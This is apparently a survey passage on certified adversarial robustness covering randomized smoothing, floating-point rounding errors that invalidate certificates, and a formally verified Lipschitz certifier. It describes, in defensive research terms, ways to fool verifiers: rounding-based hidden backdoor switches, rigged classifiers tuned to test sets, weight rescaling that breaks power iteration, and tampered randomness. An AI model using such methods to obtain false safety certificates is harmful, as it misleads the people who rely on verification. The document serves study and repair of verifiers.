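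For a wrapper on a neural network, the frozen system includes the deployment environment. A different graphics card, library version or batch size could move a few inputs across the threshold. The true error rate would probably hardly change, but strictly the bound no longer applies until someone recalibrates the wrapper. Random variation between runs doesn't invalidate the bound if it has the same distribution in deployment as during calibration.

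### Randomized smoothing: a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing applies the binomial bound to a single input and again certifies that nearby inputs get the same decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work builds on. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input. The smoothed decision is the answer that the network, called the base classifier, is most likely to give on a noisy copy.

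Suppose the top answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has at most p_B. The smoothed decision then stays the same for all inputs within the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. In practice one sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ at 0.5, a p_A of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

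The proof uses the fact that moving the input by a distance d moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes at the two inputs can differ only a little. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and it lowers the top answer's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a given point. This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Since no base classifier can do worse, the theorem needs no assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

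Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so the certifier estimates it. It guesses the top answer from 100 noisy copies, then counts how often that answer appears on 100,000 fresh copies and uses the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A. If the bound is one half or less, the certifier abstains.

If all 100,000 copies give the same answer and the failure probability is 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius possible with this many copies, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere. A hundred times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.8σ. In practice, certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize and lowers accuracy.

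Smoothing correctly classified and certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1, and 12% at a radius of 3. No other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time. Almost seven years later, the margin check of *LipNeXt* certified 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing certified a larger share at that radius, but it took 110 seconds per photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Each certificate also had a failure probability of 0.1%, so the chance of at least one failure grows when a system such as an AI agent makes many decisions.

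The certificate describes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of an input, but a deployed wrapper can sample only finitely many. Cohen and colleagues therefore have the wrapper abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the wrapper abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs, which fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can still force the wrapper to abstain by moving an input close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

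### How rounding breaks the proof

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found that the sets of noisy copies of two nearby inputs may hardly overlap when a computer adds the noise. The work appeared at a workshop in 2022 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023.

On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding noise to 0.824 can give 0.836 or 0.012, but never 0.0123, because that would take noise of −0.8117, which has four digits. Adding noise to 0 can give 0.0123. A classifier can therefore often use the last digits to identify which number the noise was added to.

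Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for a single input number. It subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On the three-digit machine, with 210/255 rounded to 0.824, it returns 1 for 0.836 but 0 for 0.0123, which comes back as 0.012.

They ran the standard certifier on this classifier with σ at 0.5 and 100,000 samples. The classifier labeled practically all noisy copies of the input 210/255 as 1, and the certifier returned a radius of 1.26. It labeled only 46% of noisy copies of the input 0 as 1, so the smoothed decision there is 0. The two inputs are 0.82 apart, which is within the certified radius, so the certificate is false. The certifier used a conservative bound, and the exact binomial bound would have given an even larger radius of 1.9.

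This happens because the guarantee relies on a false assumption, that noisy copies of one input could also have come from its neighbour. Sampling error can't explain it, and Voráček and Hein point out that the slight distortion of the bell curve from rounding isn't the cause either.

The failure gets worse as inputs get larger. Voráček and Hein found that most pixel values have a neighbouring value, at most 2/255 away, for which a noisy copy of the first has less than a 99% chance of also being a possible copy of the second. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them are changed to such a neighbour, the chance that a noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the altered one is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that any could have come from both images is at most about 2%. Without some assumption about the network,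 the votes on the original image are then almost no evidence of how the network classifies the altered one.

They used this to produce false certificates on real images. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and built a classifier to tell them apart. On 1,000 test images, the standard certifier reported 100% verified robust accuracy at a radius of 3. Yet each image had an altered version within a distance of 1 that the classifier put in the other group.

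This rigged classifier had the test images built into it, so ordinary training would be unlikely to produce one like it. A dishonest company could still use it. Voráček and Hein describe a product that runs a normal network on most inputs and switches to the rigged classifier near the images of a known test set, which would give it excellent certificates in an official evaluation. They found no false certificates for ordinary trained networks. Jin and colleagues had reported a floating-point attack on smoothing a few months earlier, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it.

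### The repair

The repair is for inputs with a limited set of values, such as pixels with whole-number brightness from 0 to 255. It rounds every noisy pixel to a whole number before passing it to the network, which removes the digits that revealed the starting point. The allowed range for the rounded values extends well below 0 and above 255, so most of the noise fits.

Rounding alone would not be enough, because the routines that generate Gaussian noise also make rounding errors. The repaired certifier therefore never generates Gaussian noise. It draws the rounded noise directly, as follows:

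1. For each whole number, calculate the area under the bell curve from half a unit below it to half a unit above. This is the probability that Gaussian noise would round to that number. The program does this once, with as many digits as necessary.
2. Divide the integers from 0 to 2^64 − 1 into consecutive blocks whose sizes match these probabilities.
3. For each pixel, draw one of these integers at random and find its block. The block gives the noise.
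4. Add the noise to the pixel. Both are whole numbers, so the sum is exact.

If a drawn integer falls exactly on a boundary between blocks, the correct noise value is uncertain, so the certifier counts that noisy copy as a vote against the top answer. The chance of this happening even once in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph is below 4 in a million.

The smoothing theorem now applies to the network together with its rounding step. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including whatever function the program actually computes, so rounding inside the network needs no separate allowance. This is an advantage over margin checks, whose bound assumes the network runs in exact real arithmetic. However, the program's answers must not depend on earlier inputs. A program that answered 0 for its first million runs and 1 afterwards could obtain false certificates.

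With the repair, the certifier gives the one-number example a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the input where the decision changes. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the certified shares before and after the repair differed by at most about one percentage point, in either direction.

The time it takes depends on whether the certifier can use the same noise for every image:

| Test set | Noisy copies | Standard method | Repaired, shared noise | Repaired, fresh noise |
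|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

These times are per image and exclude the few minutes needed to prepare the blocks. Sharing noise is fine for evaluating a test set, since each certificate remains valid, although failures are no longer independent. Sharing is riskier in deployment because the failure probability holds only if nobody chose the input with knowledge of the noise. An attacker who learns the shared noise could search for an input on which the vote is misleading. A wrapper exposed to attackers may need fresh noise, which takes about 3 times as long as the standard method on CIFAR-10 and 15 times as long on ImageNet. Voráček and Hein consider the slow sampling a matter of implementation, so a faster program may reduce the slowdown.

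The repair assumes a source of independent, unbiased random bits. Computers usually generate pseudo-random numbers by formula, and Voráček and Hein recommend the generators used in cryptography. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks that undermine smoothing by tampering with the random number generator. The altered generator still passes the official randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute.

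Inputs that can take any value, such as many sensor readings, are harder to handle. One option is to calculate new probabilities for every value of every input, which is slow. The other is to round the input, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the two from the certified radius.

### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing is still the most widely used probabilistic method. It remains slow, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the network normally has to be trained on noisy data. Researchers also use smoothing beyond images, as in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026).

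Much recent work tries to choose the noise level separately for each input, since a level that suits large radii lowers accuracy at small ones. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that this can invalidate the certificate, because the proof compares votes taken with the same noise, and an attacker who changes the input might also change the noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with a second smoothed network that picks the noise level and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final certificate uses the smaller of the two radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together. On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements over earlier methods of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, while adding about 60% to the computation.

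Discarding unreliable votes can also produce false certificates, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose a filter discards nine of every ten noisy copies of an input, and 90% of the rest agree on an answer. Only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that answer. The proof behind the radius formula applies to this 9%, not to the 90%, because the share of copies that the filter keeps can change when the input moves. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports changed decisions inside radii calculated from the kept copies alone, for a publicly released filter. Its correction calculates each answer's share from all the copies, including the discarded ones. This leaves the decisions unchanged and needs no extra runs of the network.

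The floating-point repair does not seem to have become standard. Sun and colleagues describe their certifier as the 2019 procedure with ordinary Gaussian samples. Khilji and colleagues cite Voráček and Hein but do not claim that their own certificates are sound in floating point. The number of current implementations that use the repair is unknown, because two papers are weak evidence and published descriptions can differ from the code people run.

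## 2020 to 2024: rounding errors that invalidate certificates

The false certificates for randomized smoothing depend on the added noise, so they are not evidence about certificates for methods that add no noise. Most proofs behind these noise-free certificates left out rounding. Single-precision rounding errors are usually a tiny fraction of the margin, so the omission could easily seem harmless. Between 2020 and 2024, three research groups tested that assumption by searching for false certificates. Their results depend heavily on whether the attacker controls the input, the network's weights, or neither.

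### Inputs on the edge of robustness

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that analyses the whole network instead of comparing a margin with a threshold. MIPVerify treats verification as an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and uses a commercial solver to find the permitted image with the lowest margin. If that margin is positive, it certifies the decision. A complete verifier is a good target because it certifies even barely robust decisions, and because the solver rounds its calculations.

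In their main test the network was fixed and honestly trained, and the attacker controlled only the inputs. The permitted change was up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The attack has three steps:

1. Take a certified test image and darken it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Search for the point where the certificate is about to disappear, so that lowering the factor by less than 10^-7 would lose it.
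2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image with the lowest margin. This image lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.
3. Change its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10^-7, keeping changes that lower the margin as the running network calculates it, until the network gives a different answer.

In exact arithmetic, an image for step 1 always exists because the lowest margin within the permitted changes varies continuously with the image. This margin is positive for a certified image and negative for one that the network classifies differently, so some image between them has a margin as close to zero as the attacker needs. Step 3 works because rounding makes the scores fluctuate almost randomly when the input changes by such small amounts.

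Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 certified images from each dataset, with five implementations of the network's convolutions in the software library PyTorch. They found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation used the Winograd algorithm, which calculates convolutions quickly but with larger rounding errors. With it, they found false certificates for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 6 to 16 for each of the other four implementations. An attack could therefore show that a certificate was false in one deployment environment but fail in another. Many attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time before it found an image close enough to the boundary.

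They also tried CROWN, a faster verifier that overestimates how much the scores can change. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its overestimates protected it from this attack. But the search targeted images at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, not what CROWN would.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

CROWN's conservatism did not prevent false certificates when the attacker could also design the network, as can happen when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two scores. One is the constant 10^-7, and the other comes from a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, stays at zero for every permitted input. CROWN certified that the constant is always the higher score, but for all five implementations, the search found inputs where rounding errors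 pushed the neuron above 10^-7. Extra layers can scale the scores up to a normal size so that they don't look suspicious.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used rounding to hide a switch in a network from the verifier MIPVerify. One neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is very large, for example 10^17. In double precision the sum is 1 if the 1 is added last, but 0 if it is added before −ω. The running network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver inside MIPVerify rearranges the calculation, and in the tests it lost the 1, so the verifier treated the switch as permanently off. This happened for all 8,500 combinations of settings tested, with each of three solvers.

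They then attached the switch to a handwritten-digit network trained for robustness. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch makes the network add one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, but the permitted change of 0.1 is enough to activate the switch. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original network, but the true figure was 100%.

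A weight of 10^17 is easy to notice, but the attacker can spread it over many layers. When ω is 2^54 and the network has 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2. MIPVerify still missed the switch in more than 92% of these networks, and in all of them when ω was larger.

Two standard attacks that search for a misclassified image did find the backdoor, one on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. When Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a pattern in a three-by-three patch, both attacks succeeded on fewer than 3% of the images, as on the original network. Testing the running network is therefore a useful check on a verifier, but a careful attacker can evade it.

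Zombori and colleagues' defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two large numbers then no longer cancel, and they differ by far more than 1. About half the time, this turns the switch off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but its behaviour no longer depends on a rounding error, and MIPVerify detected the switch on 98.3% of the test images. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The defence takes little compute, but it addresses only this construction, and Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

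### Ordinary models and unaltered images

Anyone who trains their own network can rule out a planted switch, and few natural images lie within 10^-7 of losing their certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) therefore starts from unaltered test images and mostly targets models that nobody designed to fail. The attacker knows the model and can query the certifier for a radius, but cannot change the model or the certifier.

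Their simplest target was a linear classifier with two possible answers. It multiplies the input values by weights w, adds a constant b, and decides by the sign of the result. Its certified radius is

R = |w · x + b| / (length of w)

This margin check has no slack because the length of w is the exact Lipschitz constant of the score. R is therefore the exact distance to the decision boundary, and a computed radius even slightly larger than R gives a false certificate.

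Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the score is 1. The true distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds √2 to 1.41 and 1/1.41 to 0.709, which becomes the certified radius. An input moved 0.708 straight towards the boundary crosses it while still within that radius.

In double precision the gap is much narrower. In one MNIST example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the altered image's computed distance from the original was 333.6087764918924. Standard attacks take steps too coarse to land in such a gap. Jin and colleagues move the image straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then try thousands of slight variations, shifting each pixel's change by at most two representable numbers up or down.

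Calculating the distance between the two images also involves rounding, so successes were counted under two models. In the weak model, ordinary floating-point software calculates the distance and may make it slightly too small, so a success may lie outside the certified radius. In the strong model, an upper bound on the true distance must be within the radius. Only a success under the strong model proves that a certificate is false, but the weak model is relevant to systems that measure distances with ordinary software.

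| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers, one per pair of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, verified by beta-CROWN | 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) | not tested |
| Ordinarily trained network, verified by a mixed-integer solver | 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) | not tested |
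| Smoothed classifiers | up to 21.11% | not tested |

For random linear classifiers, the weak attack's success rate levels off near 50%, because rounding is about as likely to lower the computed radius as to raise it. The weak attack succeeded against 44 of the 45 digit classifiers, and the strong attack against 11. The strong attack's highest success rate was 0.16%, or about three images. Even these few cases disprove the guarantee, because it allows no exceptions.

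For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, moving each image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^-5 until the network's answer changed, then running the verifier at exactly that distance. The success rates therefore apply to radii chosen to just reach the boundary. They do not estimate how often a certificate at a radius fixed in advance, such as 0.3, would be false.

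The beta-CROWN result is also narrow, because the network had a single hidden neuron, its hidden-layer weights were all positive, and it only distinguished zeros from ones. The mixed-integer solver result is stronger evidence, because that network had 100 hidden neurons, unrestricted weights and an accuracy of 96.73%. The attack's success rate was 60.76% on a similar network with only positive hidden-layer weights, which make the direction of attack easier to calculate.

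The smoothing result is the hardest to interpret because much of the attack's 21.11% success rate may come from sampling error rather than rounding error. That rate came from votes over only 100 noisy copies, with a noise level of 7 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. With 10,000 copies, it fell to 4.79%. At a noise level of 1, the rate was 0.24% with 100 copies and 0.05% with 10,000. Taking more copies reduces sampling error but should not reduce rounding error. The attack also tried 1,000 altered images for each original, which gave sampling error 1,000 chances to produce a wrong vote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

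### Why a slightly smaller radius is not a sound repair

If the rounding error is in the thirteenth decimal place, one could certify a radius of 0.3 but claim only 0.299. This would have stopped most of the attacks on ordinary models, but it is not a guarantee, because no fixed margin covers every model and input.

Jin and colleagues show this with an extreme example, a linear classifier whose computed radius is too large by as much as about 1,000. Its weights are 3.3 × 10^-9 and its constant and inputs are 3.3 × 10^9, which gives a radius of more than 10^16. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are at least 4 apart, so subtracting 0.1 leaves the computed radius unchanged.

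Reducing the radius by a fixed percentage fails too, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers can turn a tiny relative error into a large one. In single precision, 2^24 + 3 − 2^24 gives 4 instead of 3. A radius calculated from a score with that error would be a third too large.

Jia and Rinard reject the same shortcut for complete verifiers, which would be to verify a network at a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. An attacker who designs the network can make the rounding errors large enough to defeat such a reduction. For a network that its owner trained, a small reduction probably removes most false certificates, but the owner cannot know whether it is large enough without calculating a bound on the rounding error.

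### Rounded interval arithmetic

Jin and colleagues proposed calculating such a bound automatically with rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit that enclose the exact value. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower limits and adds the upper limits. To subtract, it takes the first lower limit minus the second upper limit as the new lower limit, and the first upper limit minus the second lower limit as the new upper limit. To multiply, it calculates all four products of the limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. After each operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact value always stays inside the interval.

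On the three-digit machine, √2 becomes the interval from 1.41 to 1.42. Dividing 1 by it gives an interval from 0.704 to 0.710. The certifier reports the lower limit, 0.704, which is below the true distance of 0.7071. If rounding errors accumulate, the interval widens and the reported radius shrinks, so the user loses some certificates but doesn't get false ones.

Their theorem covers any certifier that is sound in exact arithmetic and computes its radius through a chain of operations that each have a sound interval version. Running the chain on intervals and returning the lower end of the final interval gives a radius no larger than the exact one. The proof goes through the chain one operation at a time, showing that if the intervals going into an operation contain the exact values, so does the interval coming out.

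This repair reduced the success rate against random linear classifiers to 0% in both the weak and the strong model. Jin and colleagues did not test the repair on neural networks. Murray calls the technique an established remedy and gives the neural network verifier PyRAT as an example of a tool that uses it.

Rounding occurs in both the certifier's computation and the network's, but the theorem covers only the certifier's. It treats the scores f(x) as exact, although a running network has already rounded them. The network also rounds its scores at every nearby input, which can shift its decision boundary slightly. Even for linear classifiers, the theorem therefore does not rule out a flipped decision just inside the repaired radius, although the search found none.

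This limit also distinguishes between the earlier attacks. In the switch built by Zombori and colleagues, the rounding error occurred in the solver, so sound interval arithmetic inside the verifier should detect it. Their preliminary tests are consistent with this. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, did not wrongly certify networks containing the switch, but three verifiers that rely on other methods did. One of these, RefinePoly, wrongly certified 33 of 980 images, although it combines a mixed-integer solver with bounds intended to allow for rounding.

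Jia and Rinard's edge images would remain a problem even if the verifier made no errors, because the running network would still differ from the exact one. A verifier can extend its intervals to cover the network's own operations, but this requires knowing how the software performs them. Later work on deployed programs examined this difficulty.

Jia and Rinard suggest removing the network's rounding errors instead. If every value inside the network is a multiple of some step s and every weight is a multiple of a step t, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s × t. If s × t is also more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. The verifier's results then match the network's exactly. However, this makes the network much coarser, and they note that there was relatively little research on training such networks.

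### How much violations at the edge matter

All the violations on ordinary models lie at the very edge of the certified radius. These accidental errors disprove a theorem about the software, but it is reasonable to argue that they don't make an honestly trained system noticeably less safe. A radius such as 0.3 is a rough guess at what an attacker might do, and a person who accepts 0.3 would hardly object to 0.2999999. The argument fails when someone else supplies the network, because the backdoor changed the answer well inside the radius and on every image.

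Voráček and Hein argued in 2022 that rounding errors posed little risk to Lipschitz-based certificates in particular. They put the rounding error in single precision at about 10^-8 and suggested treating it as an attacker who can change every value in every layer by that much. A network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant would not magnify these changes significantly.

Rough arithmetic supports them for typical networks. Errors of 10^-8 in each of 128 neurons form an error vector of length about 10^-7. The whole globally robust CIFAR-10 network of 2021 could magnify an error about 16 times. Even if the later layers alone magnified this one that much, the margin would move by only about 2 × 10^-6, and that network needed a margin of about 2.2 for a certificate at its standard radius.

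But the estimate assumes that the numbers inside the network are of ordinary size. Rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, and a Lipschitz constant limits how much the outputs can differ between inputs but not how large those numbers are. Voráček and Hein wrote that the errors would "likely be very small", but that they could not quantify the errors for all networks. They added that a program could make the certificates sound by tracking the errors during each run. They also considered the problem fixable for the other verifiers, and noted that some already allowed for rounding.

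*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), a report on the field's annual contest, found that serious soundness bugs were rare but that "few or none of the submitted tools are floating point sound". The contest itself later ran into floating-point problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so one set of results allowed a tolerance of 10^-6.

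When VNN-COMP allowed a tolerance in checking counterexamples, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both answers as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the removal of this tolerance and notes that cases extremely close to a boundary may still depend on numerical details.

By the end of 2024, none of these attacks had targeted a Lipschitz margin check on a deep network, the kind of wrapper for which the reassuring argument was strongest. The attacks on linear classifiers do not show whether such a check would fail, because a linear classifier's Lipschitz constant is exact and leaves no slack to absorb a rounding error. Murray called it an open question whether the slack in a deep network's constant was enough, and later tested this directly.

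## 2025: a certifier with machine-checked code, and the faults it exposed in an earlier one

A margin check can issue false certificates even without rounding errors in the network, because its code may contain mistakes. The 2021 proof for globally robust networks covers the method but not the code that Leino and colleagues published with it. While writing a certifier whose code a computer could prove correct, Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the 2021 code that an attacker could exploit. Two were ordinary bugs, which they reported to the developers, and the third came from floating-point arithmetic.

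### Three faults in the 2021 certifier

The most damaging fault makes the Lipschitz constant too small when a layer has small weights. To find how much a layer can magnify a change, the code repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a vector and rescales the result to length 1 by dividing it by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first adds 10^-9 to the length.

This addition is harmless for ordinary weights. But suppose a layer consists of a single weight of 10^-5. Each round applies the weight twice, so the first round shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10^-10. Dividing by 10^-10 + 10^-9 gives a vector of length 0.09 instead of 1, and the vector keeps shrinking in later rounds. The code's final estimate for this layer is 9.43 × 10^-6, which is below the true value of 10^-5.

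An attacker can exploit this without changing the network's behaviour. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the scores and the true Lipschitz constants stay practically the same, but the calculated constants become far too small.

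At a radius of 1.58, the 2021 certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% for this network, certifying nearly every correctly classified image. Networks trained for robustness had reached only 62.8% at that radius in 2021. For 8,682 of the certified test images, Tobler and colleagues found an altered image within the radius that changed the decision. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 decisions could have been stable, so the true robust accuracy was no higher than about 13%.

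Someone could post such a network online and advertise it as robust, and the 2021 code would appear to confirm the claim. An attacker could also supply only badly scaled starting weights, which can still cause false certificates after the user has trained the network for robustness.

Another fault concerns tied scores. The "not certified" score should come from the rivals alone, so the code has to leave out the top answer. It did this by removing every answer whose score equalled the top score, including any tied rivals. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain, the "not certified" score becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the decision at every radius. Yet such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, where the smallest change can alter the answer.

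An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. Their networks had no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. An input of all zeros therefore always gives scores of zero, and the old code wrongly certifies it.

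The floating-point fault affects networks with extremely small weights. In an example with two weights of about 1.2 × 10^-38 and opposite signs, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every decision at every radius. This probably happened because the code squared the weights to calculate a length, and the squares were too small for single precision and became zero. Halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's can produce this fault in a normal network too.

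### Why power iteration is unsafe

Fixing the two bugs would not have made the 2021 certifier sound, because it calculates spectral norms by power iteration, which gives estimates that are too low. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, states the theorem behind the margin check for a network whose constant is known. The check can also safely use a number above the true constant, but using one below it invalidates the guarantee.

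Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the layer's weight matrix and Mᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Each step turns the vector further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate of the spectral norm is

(length of Mv) / (length of v)

The estimate is how much M stretches one particular vector. The spectral norm is the most M can stretch any vector, so in exact arithmetic the estimate never exceeds it and is usually lower.

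Leino and colleagues wrote that power iteration "must be run to convergence" before anyone uses the network's certificates. But its estimate normally approaches the true value without reaching it. If the starting vector has no component in the most-stretched direction, the estimate can settle on a much smaller number.

Power iteration converges slowly when a matrix stretches two directions by almost the same amount. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) constructs such matrices for a network with 27 layers and 65,536 inputs per layer. Power iteration took about 1,000 steps per layer to get within 10% of the network's Lipschitz constant and more than 10,000 to get within 1%, while many published methods use far fewer.

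These matrices were designed to be difficult, so the result doesn't show that trained networks need as many steps. Trained networks may still be a concern, though, because training for a small estimated constant rewards weights whose constant power iteration underestimates. The same work proves that a random starting vector is unlikely to do much worse than in these examples. One could therefore add an allowance for the remaining error, but the resulting bound would hold only with high probability.

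### Gram iteration

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a method from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. That norm is easy to calculate and never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be much larger.

To reduce the excess, Gram iteration replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is exactly the square of M's. In the new matrix, the greatest stretch stands out more from the others, so the Frobenius norm overestimates it by a smaller proportion. The method repeats this n times and then undoes the squaring by taking the square root n times:

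bound = (Frobenius norm of the nth matrix)^(1/2^n)

A layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, b) has a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The squares of the entries add up to 3, so the initial bound is √3, or about 1.732. After one step the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The squares add up to 7, so the Frobenius norm is √7, and its square root gives a bound of 1.627. After two steps the rows are (2, 3) and (3, 5), the squares add up to 47, and the bound is 1.618.

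The true spectral norm of this matrix is (1 + √5)/2, or 1.61803 to five decimal places. Power iteration, started from the vector (1, 0), approaches the same number from the other side:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.73205 |
| 1 | 1.58114 | 1.62658 |
| 2 | 1.61722 | 1.61813 |
| 3 | 1.61802 | 1.61803 |

After three steps, the Gram bound is still too high by about 0.00000002, which is an error on the safe side.

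Gram iteration also needs far fewer steps, because each step squares the previous result. Twelve steps raise MᵀM to the power of 2,048, which would take power iteration 2,048 steps. The overestimate is limited for every matrix. In a layer with 128 neurons, the Frobenius norm is at most √128 times the spectral norm, so after 11 steps the bound is at most 0.12% too high. Over eight such layers, the total overestimate is less than 1%. However, each step multiplies two whole matrices, which takes much more computation than the matrix-vector multiplication in power iteration.

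### What the computer proved

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each routine requires and what it must achieve, and Dafny tries to prove that the code meets this specification for every permitted input.

In the first of its two stages, the program reads the weights and calculates a Lipschitz constant for the margin between each pair of answers. It bounds the spectral norms by Gram iteration and combines the bounds using the product formula that Tsuzuku and colleagues used. The specification requires each constant to be valid for any two inputs.

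In the second stage, the program takes a list of scores, a radius and the stored constants, and performs the margin check. The specification for this stage covers every network and input that could have produced the scores, as long as the constants are valid for that network. If the program certifies the decision, the network must make the same decision for every input within the radius of the original. The program therefore doesn't need the input itself, but the user has to make sure that the scores and the constants come from the same network.

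Code with the tie fault could not meet this specification. The verified program excludes only the top answer from the comparison, identifying it by its position in the list rather than by its score. Any answer tied with it stays in the comparison with a margin of zero. Since the margin must be greater than the threshold, the program does not certify a tie even at a radius of zero.

Exact fractions prevent rounding errors, but the numbers in Gram iteration quickly become enormous. So after each step, the program divides the matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and cuts every entry off after 16 decimal places. Cutting off digits could make the calculated norm too small, so the program also bounds the norm of the part it removed and adds that bound to the result. If r is the number it divided by, b the bound for the shortened matrix and e the bound on the removed part, the bound for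 the matrix before that step is √(r × (b + e)).

Most square roots are not fractions, so the program rounds them up. It uses Heron's method, which starts with a number r that is at least √x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of r and x/r. For √2, starting from 2, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, and the true value is 1.414214. The result is never too low, because the average of two positive numbers whose product is x is at least √x. The program stops when a step changes the result by no more than 10^-11.

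This stopping rule can make the bound much too large for tiny numbers. For the network with weights of about 10^-38, the true constant is 2.4 × 10^-38, but the verified program returns 7.3 × 10^-12. That bound is still safe because it is above the true constant, unlike the 2021 code's result of 0.

The Dafny proof assumes three standard mathematical facts without proving them:

- The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how much a single row of weights can magnify a change to the row's own length.
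- The spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M.
- The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

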